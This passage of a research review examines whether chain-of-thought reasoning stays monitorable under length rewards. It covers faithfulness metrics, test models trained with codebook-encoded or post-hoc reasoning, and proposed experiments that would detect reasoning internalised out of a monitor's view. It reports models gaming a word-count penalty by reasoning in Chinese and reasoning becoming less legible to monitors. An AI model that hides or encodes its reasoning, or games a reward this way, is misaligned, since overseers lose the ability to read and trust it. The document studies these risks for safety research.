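| L1, 3,000 tokens | 26.4% | 25.3% | 20.3% |

The score fell significantly in 11 of the 15 settings. Shorter text alone doesn't explain these drops, because Qwen3-8B's score rose even though the group length reward cut its reasoning by 65%.

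Most of the loss in faithfulness came from less consistent answers. If a model's answer to the same question varies between attempts, an outsider cannot use its CoT to predict which answer it will give. Lewis-Lim and colleagues sampled ten answers per question and found that changes in faithfulness correlated more strongly with changes in consistency (0.87) than with changes in length (0.46). They estimated that lower consistency accounted for more than half of the loss in 8 of the 11 settings.

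Olmo's diabetes predictions show how this happens. The original model predicted diabetes for every patient with glucose in the diabetic range and no diabetes for 99% of the others, and its reasoning treated glucose as the deciding factor. After L1 training, with a target of 1,000 tokens, it predicted diabetes in 91% of attempts for patients in the diabetic range, about half for prediabetic patients and a quarter for those with normal glucose. Its reasoning still presented glucose as the main risk factor, but its answers no longer followed glucose reliably. Faithfulness on this task fell from 76.7% to 11.8%.

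Lower consistency could mean that the missing text wasn't redundant and had helped the model settle on an answer. However, L1 training also seems to have done more general damage. With a target of 3,000 tokens, Olmo's accuracy on 500 MATH problems fell from 92% to 67%, although it wrote only 1,422 tokens on average. Consistency also rose on some tasks, including one about bank marketing, where Qwen3-4B went from 74.7% to between 83% and 85% after L1 training.

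### Monitorability with less text

Monitorability was better preserved. Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured it much as Xiong and colleagues did, by adding cues to the questions. In one test, the cue revealed the user's views. Even with reasoning up to 70% shorter, no trained model scored more than 0.08 below its original version, because the reasoning usually still described the user and related the answer to their views.

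In the other test, a medical question came with a remark such as "Most of your colleagues believe that A is the correct answer". Most scores fell by 0.1 or less, but with L1's 512-token target they fell by more than 0.2 for all three models, and Qwen3-4B went from 0.87 to 0.62. Sometimes the shorter reasoning left out the remark. In other cases it mentioned the remark as confirmation of a medical argument, so the monitor had no reason to treat the remark as the cause of the answer.

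The drop depended more on how much shorter the text was than the original model's than on its actual length. At the 512-token target, Olmo wrote more than Qwen3-8B did after ThinkPrune, but scored 0.49, compared with Qwen's 0.83.

Neither measure directly tests whether a model relies on its chain of thought. A model could choose its answer first and then write an accurate account of the factors behind it, and that account could help an outsider predict its other answers just as well. The monitorability score, like other tests with hints, measures whether the model discloses those factors.

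### When the two rewards conflict

Lewis-Lim and colleagues cite a framework for predicting, before training, how a reward on the reasoning text will affect monitoring. It assumes that the text starts out transparent. The prediction depends on whether text that earns a high reward can still describe the computation the model needs for a good output. If it can't, the reward on the text conflicts with the reward on the output, and the reasoning should become harder to monitor. If it can, the rewards are orthogonal, or aligned if producing high-scoring text also leads to better outputs. A reward for writing in capital letters is orthogonal, because a model can describe any plan in capitals.

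The paper that introduced the framework tests it with a length penalty on a task in which a model tracks a series of coin flips. The model has to write down the state of the coins after each flip, so penalising text beyond a fixed threshold conflicts with answering correctly. Under the penalty, the model began to use abbreviations that a reader could no longer interpret with certainty, and monitorability fell sharply. But the abbreviations are still written steps, so the model may have depended on its text as much as before. In that case, the penalty made the reasoning harder to read without moving it inside the model.

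MacDermott, Wei and colleagues, in *Reasoning under pressure* (2025), measured whether a monitor could use a model's reasoning to predict a key hidden variable, controlling for the model's accuracy. Neither a length penalty nor a KL penalty consistently changed this monitorability, but penalising the model when the monitor was right reduced it. According to Lewis-Lim and colleagues, the length penalty counted words, and some models learned to get around it by reasoning in Chinese. Chinese doesn't put spaces between words, so long passages probably counted as short ones.

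These results are compatible if the effect of a length reward depends on how much spare text the model starts with. A reasoning model that writes thousands of tokens on a mathematics problem can drop most of them and still describe its method, so the rewards hardly conflict. In the coin task, nearly every token records something the model needs. L1's shortest target is probably closer to the coin task, which would explain why monitorability dropped most at that target. The tests also need different amounts of text, since a model can acknowledge a colleague's opinion in one sentence but needs many entries to record a series of flips. Controlling for accuracy may widen the difference further, because it excludes any loss of monitorability caused by the model doing worse at the task.

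### Accuracy without the text

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, come closer to measuring reliance. They trained OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B on graduate-level science questions with a length penalty that applies only when every response in a group is correct. The penalty is 0 up to the group's median length and rises to 1 for the longest response. After 200 training steps, the average CoT on similar test questions had shrunk from 71 sentences to 24, and accuracy had fallen from 50% to 44%.

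They then cut each CoT off at successive points and had the model continue from there. A passage counted as consequential if including it changed the probability of the original final answer by more than 0.10. At least one such passage appeared in 42% of CoTs before the length training and 37% afterwards. Of all passages, 29% were consequential before and 26% afterwards. Both differences are within the margin of error.

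The penalty seems to have removed consequential passages and those without influence at a similar rate. If it had removed only those without influence, the remaining text should have contained a much higher proportion of consequential ones. The model may have learned to do without some of the consequential passages, or it may have lost them along with some of its accuracy. The test can't separate these explanations, because the model could go on reasoning after every cut and never had to answer with no text.

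The missing measurement is accuracy without written reasoning, before and after length training. When Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with the group length reward, its average reasoning on the MATH problems fell from 4,406 tokens to 855, while its accuracy went from 92% to 91%. They did not ask their models to answer immediately, so these results don't show whether the reasoning moved inside the model. If accuracy on immediate answers stayed the same, the training probably just made the written reasoning more concise. If that accuracy rose substantially, and rose less in an otherwise identical run without the length reward, the reward had taught the model to solve some problems without writing. The main results for ThinkPrune and L1 don't settle the question either, because they compare longer reasoning with shorter reasoning.

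## Which tests can tell incidental from trained internalisation

A model that internalised its reasoning incidentally could give the same answers as one trained to do so, and could react the same way when someone alters its chain of thought. Telling them apart requires knowing what the model could do before training, what it can do afterwards without a chain of thought, and how it reaches its answers. Tests on the finished model provide only some of this information.

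### Removing, rewording and swapping the text

Liu and colleagues proposed three measures that compare the probability of a model's answer before and after a change to its CoT. The model first writes its reasoning and answer as usual. Let p be the probability of that answer given the original reasoning, and p′ its probability after the change. The common formula is

$$M=\frac{\log p-\log p'}{-(\log p+\log p')}$$

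which lies between −1 and 1.

- Necessity removes the reasoning and adds an instruction not to think.
- Substantivity replaces the reasoning with text of the same length about an unrelated task.
- Paraphrasability has another model reword the reasoning. It uses the formula with the sign reversed, so a harmful rewording gives a negative score.

If p is 0.9 and removing the text lowers the probability to 0.1, Necessity is 0.91. If the probability stays at 0.9, Necessity is 0. Liu and colleagues expect the following signatures.

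| Kind of reasoning | Necessity | Paraphrasability | Substantivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | positive | about 0 | positive |
| Encoded | positive | negative | positive |
| Internalised | positive | about 0 | about 0 |
| Post-hoc | about 0 | no prediction | no prediction |

In encoded reasoning, the text carries information in a code, so rewording it destroys the information. A model with internalised reasoning, in Liu and colleagues' broad sense, still needs some text to compute over, but the text can be about any subject. Similarly, the transformers in Pfau, Merrill and Bowman's study could compute over dots.

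GPT-2 after stepwise internalisation doesn't fit this signature. It multiplies nine-digit numbers without any reasoning text, so its Necessity would be near 0, as it would be for a post-hoc reasoner or a model that could always do the task directly. The three measures can indicate that a model doesn't need its reasoning text now, but not whether it needed that text earlier.

### Test models with known faults

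To check the measures, Liu and colleagues built models with known faults. They started from Olmo-3-7B-Think, an open reasoning model, and used three puzzles: making a string of ones and zeros alternate, calculating dates, and finding the largest connected area in a grid. For each puzzle, they fine-tuned four versions on 5,000 examples each.

- The healthy version learned from correct, unaltered reasoning.
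- The encoded version learned from reasoning in which a fixed codebook replaced numbers and key terms. In the grid puzzle, 1 became "minnow" and 3 became "tuna".
- The internalised version learned to write reasoning about a different puzzle and then give the right answer to the original question.
- The post-hoc version saw the correct answer in the prompt and learned to write the usual reasoning before repeating it.

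During fine-tuning, Necessity distinguished the post-hoc version, Paraphrasability the encoded one and Substantivity the internalised one. The signals developed at different speeds. The signal for encoded reasoning was weak, and on the grid puzzle it later faded. In a check with different paraphrasing methods, the encoded version's average score was between −0.02 and −0.05. A score of −0.05 means that the answer's probability falls from 90% to 89%. Liu and colleagues also found it hard to train the encoded and internalised versions without losing accuracy.

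All these models came from supervised fine-tuning, so the results don't establish that faults that develop during reinforcement learning would produce the same test results. Some of the tests were also easier than they would be after reinforcement learning. When Liu and colleagues removed the post-hoc version's reasoning, the prompt still contained the correct answer, so the model only had to copy it. The internalised version had instructions to write about another puzzle, so the swapped-in text was the kind it had learned to produce. A model that stopped depending on its reasoning text because of outcome rewards would have neither the answer in its prompt nor practice in writing about unrelated puzzles.

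Necessity can also rise because training makes a model more confident when it has the text, even if the model does just as well without the text as before. Suppose the model gives its answer a probability of 0.9 without any text, both before and after training. If its probability with the text rises from 0.95 to 0.999, Necessity rises from 0.35 to 0.98. Anyone who tracks these measures through a training run should therefore report the two probabilities as well.

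### When a model fails without its text

A model that has learned to think before every answer may do badly when a prompt forbids thinking, even if its weights could produce the answer. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that heavy training on one CoT format could inflate their scores in this way. In the loan-approval experiment, changing only the instructions raised the model's accuracy when it answered without reasoning.

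*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* reports a more extreme case, in which Kimi-K2.5 classified film reviews as positive or negative with 79% accuracy when it wrote its reasoning, but only 3% when told to answer directly. Three formats for the direct prompt each scored 0%, and the paper concludes that the model can't answer without reasoning. But guessing between two labels would score about 50%. A score near 0 suggests that the model wasn't giving usable answers, so the test shows little about whether it can classify reviews without reasoning.

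Attention masks can test reliance on reasoning without an unusual prompt. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* keeps the reasoning but blocks the answer tokens from attending to it, then measures how much the distribution of answers changes. The paper tested this on science questions with misleading hints. When the hint changed the answer, Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89% of cases and a distilled 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model in 54%. Blocking the reasoning changed the DeepSeek model's answers more, so it ranked as more dependent on its text. The paper considers this ranking wrong because it uses acknowledgement of the hint as its standard of faithfulness. But the ranking could be right about reliance, since Lewis-Lim and colleagues also found that distilled models relied most on their text. For a model never trained with such a mask, though, the mask may be as unfamiliar as a prompt that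 forbids thinking.

A better check is to fine-tune a copy of the model briefly on direct answers and then test it again without chain-of-thought. If accuracy jumps after a few hundred examples, the model probably already had the ability and only needed practice with the format. The fine-tuning could also teach the task itself, so the checkpoint from before reinforcement learning should get the same fine-tuning as a comparison. The examples should come from easier problems or a different task, and be too few to teach a long calculation.

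Even if a model really can't answer without writing text, the task may not require it. *Ceiling of a Task* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) trained small transformers to combine a list of operations and write down the running result after each one. In one version, the operations were rearrangements of five objects, which a single pass can't combine when the list is long. In the other, they were additions that wrap around after 59, which a single pass can handle. When the text was replaced with filler, accuracy fell from 100% to about 1 in 60 on both versions, which is chance level because each has 60 possible answers. The models had learned to take the answer from the text and had never practised adding the numbers directly.

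Language models had been expected to do better on the additions, but the accuracy of Qwen3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters also fell to 3% or less without chain-of-thought. With chain-of-thought, the largest model solved 60% of problems with four additions.

Model size also complicates comparisons. He et al. removed the written reasoning of four models on 500 competition problems from the MATH dataset. Without it, accuracy ranged from 13% to 33% and was highest for the largest model, while the written reasoning added 52 to 60 percentage points for each model. A newer, larger model may therefore answer more questions directly for reasons unrelated to reinforcement learning. Comparing checkpoints of the same model avoids this problem.

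### Reinforcement-learning checkpoints without their text

He and colleagues also tested Qwen3 models at different stages of GRPO training. Some models were rewarded for correct answers, while others were rewarded at random. The table gives accuracy on the MATH problems with the model's own reasoning and with an empty reasoning section.

| Starting model | Reward | Training steps | With text | Without text |
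|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | correct answers | 25 | 89.1% | 29.7% |
| Qwen3-4B | correct answers | 425 | 57.3% | 21.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | correct answers | 45 | 85.3% | 30.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | correct answers | 255 | 78.2% | 27.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | random | 30 | 61.5% | 32.0% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | random | 300 | 64.4% | 31.0% |

Accuracy without text did not rise in any of these runs, so they show no sign of internalisation. But the runs are a poor test of whether successful training causes internalisation, because accuracy with text fell in both runs that rewarded correct answers. The 4B model's first checkpoint also answered only 64 problems, while the later one answered 500.

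He and colleagues excluded three other checkpoints from their main comparison because the reasoning text had no effect on the final answer. One was a Qwen3-8B model trained with a random reward, which scored 32.5% whether it had its full reasoning, shuffled reasoning or none. Similar models score about the same without text, so this model had probably stopped producing useful reasoning without learning to reason internally. A study that automatically excludes such checkpoints could also miss real cases in which the text no longer affects the answer.

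### Changing a single step

Step-level tests leave most of the reasoning intact, so they put the model in a more familiar situation, but they are harder to interpret when the answer stays the same. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) describes a model that miscalculates a triangle's hypotenuse as 16, then uses the correct value, 13, in the next step without mentioning the error. If a researcher inserts such an error and the model silently corrects it, the answer won't change, even though the model may be using the rest of the text.

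Deletion tests can also miss dependence when the written reasoning is redundant. On grade-school word problems, Kimi-K2.5 scored 96% with written reasoning and 2% without it, yet deleting a single sentence changed its answer only about 1% of the time. The 2% may again reflect a failure to answer in the required format. But even a model that depended entirely on its written reasoning could keep its answer after a deletion if other sentences contained the same information. OpenAI's o4-mini changed its answer after 88% of deletions on the same problems, possibly because it wrote fewer redundant steps.

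Ye, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, prevent later text from repairing the error by cutting off everything after the corrupted step. They measure the margin between the model's score for the correct answer token and its highest score for any other token, and calculate

$$\text{NLDD}=100\times\frac{\text{margin}_{\text{clean}}-\text{margin}_{\text{corrupted}}}{|\text{margin}_{\text{clean}}|}$$

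NLDD divides each margin by the typical spread of the model's scores, so models with different scales can be compared. If corrupting a step lowers the margin from 4 to 1, NLDD is 75. If the margin rises to 6, NLDD is −50.

Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B scored above 96 on grade-school word problems. Gemma-2-9B got 99% of a set of logic problems right but scored −52.5 on them, meaning that damaging its reasoning made it more confident in the correct answer. None of these tests followed a model through reinforcement learning. Ye and colleagues also remove the later steps along with the correct value, so part of any drop in confidence may come from the missing text. Comparing the results with those for reasoning cut at the same place, but without the error, would separate the two effects.

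The content of the remaining text also matters. When He et al. kept the first quarter, half and three quarters of Qwen3-32B's reasoning on AIME 2024, accuracy was 13%, 33% and 60%. The correct answer already appeared in the kept part for 16%, 38% and 68% of problems. Corrupting a calculation may therefore have no effect if the answer appears again later.

He et al. conclude from their theory that if a model keeps its accuracy after a change to the text, whatever the change left intact was enough for the answer. A drop in accuracy shows that the text's content mattered, but only if the change removed all of that content. He et al. prove that two transformers can write identical text and both be right every time, yet one still answers correctly after the tokens are shuffled while the other falls to chance. So a drop after shuffling or rewording shows how a particular model reads its text, not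 what information the text contains. This means a negative Paraphrasability score can come from sensitivity to wording as well as from a hidden code.

### Four training runs from one checkpoint

A more direct experiment would start four training runs from the same checkpoint, on the same problems:

- The text run uses outcome rewards and lets the model write its reasoning.
- The direct run uses outcome rewards but makes the model answer immediately.
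- The length run adds a penalty for long reasoning to the text run.
- The stepwise run trains on worked solutions and gradually removes the written steps.

The 40-task study by Yu and colleagues already includes the text and direct runs, but it doesn't test how well the model from the text run answers directly. The worked solutions for the stepwise run could come from the starting model's own correct responses, so that no stronger model is involved. The stepwise run would still differ from the others because it trains on correct answers instead of rewards. A short supervised run on the answers alone would show how much this difference matters.

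The task needs known intermediate results and problems of adjustable length. The chain identification task of Ran-Milo and colleagues has both, but it has only two possible end points, so guessing is right 50% of the time. The rearrangement task has 60 possible answers, and the arrangement after each step is a clear target for measurement. Some problems should be short enough to solve in one forward pass and others too long.

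The starting model must also make mistakes. Reinforcement learning had no effect on a transformer that already solved every rearrangement problem, so He and colleagues stopped the supervised training earlier.

Each checkpoint should answer the test problems with its own reasoning, with no reasoning, and with reasoning swapped in, preferably from another problem of the same kind. Removing the reasoning tests whether the model can do without it. The swap tests whether the model uses the reasoning when it is present. Suppose the question is 12 × 34, but the reasoning contains 260 + 52 from a solution to 13 × 24. A model that answers 312 has followed the reasoning, and one that answers 408 has worked from the question.

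Frequent measurements matter because the relation between the written steps and the answer can change during training. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) trained transformers from scratch to write their steps and found that the answers became accurate before the steps did. With longer training, the steps and answers became consistent with each other. The written steps could therefore look less important at an early checkpoint than they later become.

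### Reading the results

In this example with invented numbers, the starting model solves 60% of the problems with a chain of thought and 20% without one. In every outcome, accuracy with a chain of thought rises to 85%.

| | With text | Without text | With swapped text | Without text, after brief fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60% | 20% | 5% | 23% |
| Outcome 1 | 85% | 22% | 4% | 25% |
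| Outcome 2 | 85% | 22% | 4% | 68% |
| Outcome 3 | 85% | 70% | 6% | 72% |
| Outcome 4 | 85% | 70% | 67% | 72% |

In outcome 1, reliance persists. The reliance gap has grown from 40 points to 63, and fine-tuning on direct answers hardly changes the result. Outcome 2 looks the same until fine-tuning shows that the model could solve most of the problems directly but didn't do so when asked. Without that check, a researcher would wrongly conclude that the training had taught the model almost nothing it could do without writing out its reasoning.

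Outcomes 3 and 4 fit internalisation, but they also fit a separate direct route, such as a shortcut that never involved the written steps. In outcome 3, the model can answer directly but still follows its text when it has one, so a monitor could learn something from the text. In outcome 4, the text has little influence on the answer.

Accuracy with and without CoT can also rise together. *Where Do CoT Training Gains Land in LLM based Agents?* (2026) reports that as training with CoT continued, models became better at choosing the right action both after reasoning and directly from the prompt. In the invented example, accuracy might rise from 20% to 45% without CoT and from 60% to 85% with it. The gap would stay at 40 points, so the gap alone would not show that the model had learned to solve many more problems directly.

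### Internalised steps or a separate route

Comparing the text run with the direct run gives a first indication of whether writing the steps helped the model learn to answer without them. Suppose the model from the text run scores 70% when it answers without text. If the direct run also reaches 70%, outcome rewards can teach a direct method without any written steps, so the result is not evidence of internalisation. If the direct run stalls at 30%, the written steps probably contributed to what the model learned. But the effect may be indirect, because a model that solves more problems with text also gets more training signal.

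The next step is to look for the intermediate results inside the network. A linear probe is a simple classifier that learns to predict a value, such as the partial product 360, from a model's activations. Researchers should apply it while the model answers without text, because otherwise the probe might pick up a number that is already written down. They should also test for values that don't appear in the written solution, because the multiplication model that Bai and colleagues studied had internalised column sums instead of the rows it used to write.

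Researchers may be able to decode a value that the model doesn't use, as with Coconut's vectors. On a bracket-matching task, Ye and colleagues could read the number of open brackets from Gemma's activations with 82% accuracy, but the model solved none of the problems. The probes therefore need a follow-up with activation patching, in which researchers replace the activations for an intermediate result with those from another problem. If the model uses that result, its answer should change to match.

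The rearrangement experiments include a clear example of a separate route. For one set of operations, part of the result doesn't depend on the order of the operations. Four-layer models trained to answer without written reasoning learned to find this part almost perfectly and guessed the rest from four possibilities, which made them right 25% of the time, far above chance. A method exists for solving the whole problem in one pass, but the models didn't learn it.

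Longer problems can help expose such shortcuts. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a model trained on 8-step problems solves 70% of them without text. On 12-step problems, it might solve 10% if it learned a shortcut specific to the training problems, but 55% if it internalised the procedure. Even an internalised procedure would fail on long enough problems. In experiments by He and colleagues, models trained to track rearrangements without text managed about 8 steps with two layers, 30 with four and 110 with eight.

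Success on longer problems is stronger evidence of internalisation than failure is against it, since a model can internalise a procedure and still be unable to apply it to unfamiliar lengths. If the model from the stepwise run also fails at 12 steps, failure in the text run isn't evidence of a shortcut.

### What each view predicts

The views make different predictions about accuracy without text, measured after brief fine-tuning on direct answers.

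| Run | Dependence persists | Dependence fades | Internalisation needs special training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Stays low on long problems | Rises wherever a direct method works well enough | Stays low, even where the stepwise run succeeds |
| Direct | Stays low on long problems | Rises on the same problems as in the text run | Stalls when the answer needs many intermediate results |
| Length | Stays low, and accuracy with text falls once the penalty removes necessary steps | Rises faster than in the text run | Rises little, unless the penalty happens to act as a curriculum |
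| Stepwise | Rises only on problems that fit into one pass | Rises, as in the text run but sooner | Rises where both the text and direct runs fail |

If accuracy without text stays low in the text run, the result fits both the view that dependence persists and the view that internalisation needs special training. The stepwise run can separate them. If it fails on the same problems, they may be too long for one forward pass, as the depth argument holds. If it succeeds, the network had enough depth, but the outcome reward didn't lead it to use that depth. The stepwise run should count as a failure only after it has had time to recover from the last removal, since the parity model of Huang and colleagues needed time to recover after each stage.

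The important evidence for the fading view is a rise in the text run. If the intermediate results appear in the activations and affect the answer, and the direct run has not learned the same method, the rise is probably incidental internalisation. A rise only in the length run would suggest that the penalty caused it. If the text run also learns to ignore swapped text, the model neither needs nor uses its reasoning text.

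He and colleagues made part of this comparison with small transformers. They first trained four-layer models to write out the running arrangement for lists of 32 rearrangements, then continued training with outcome rewards, using GRPO or one of two similar algorithms. The final models were 71% to 80% accurate when they wrote out the running arrangement. Without it, they were 1.4% to 1.9% accurate, which is no better than guessing. Four layers can handle lists of this length without text. When He and colleagues trained models to answer that way and gave them the correct running result at every position, accuracy collapsed only on lists of 64.

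This is evidence that internalisation needs special training, at least for small models on this task. However, the reinforcement learning lasted only 1,500 steps, and the experiment didn't include brief fine-tuning on direct answers. Transformers trained to write out simple additions also fell to chance when they had to answer without writing them out, so the low scores may be partly due to a lack of practice at answering directly.
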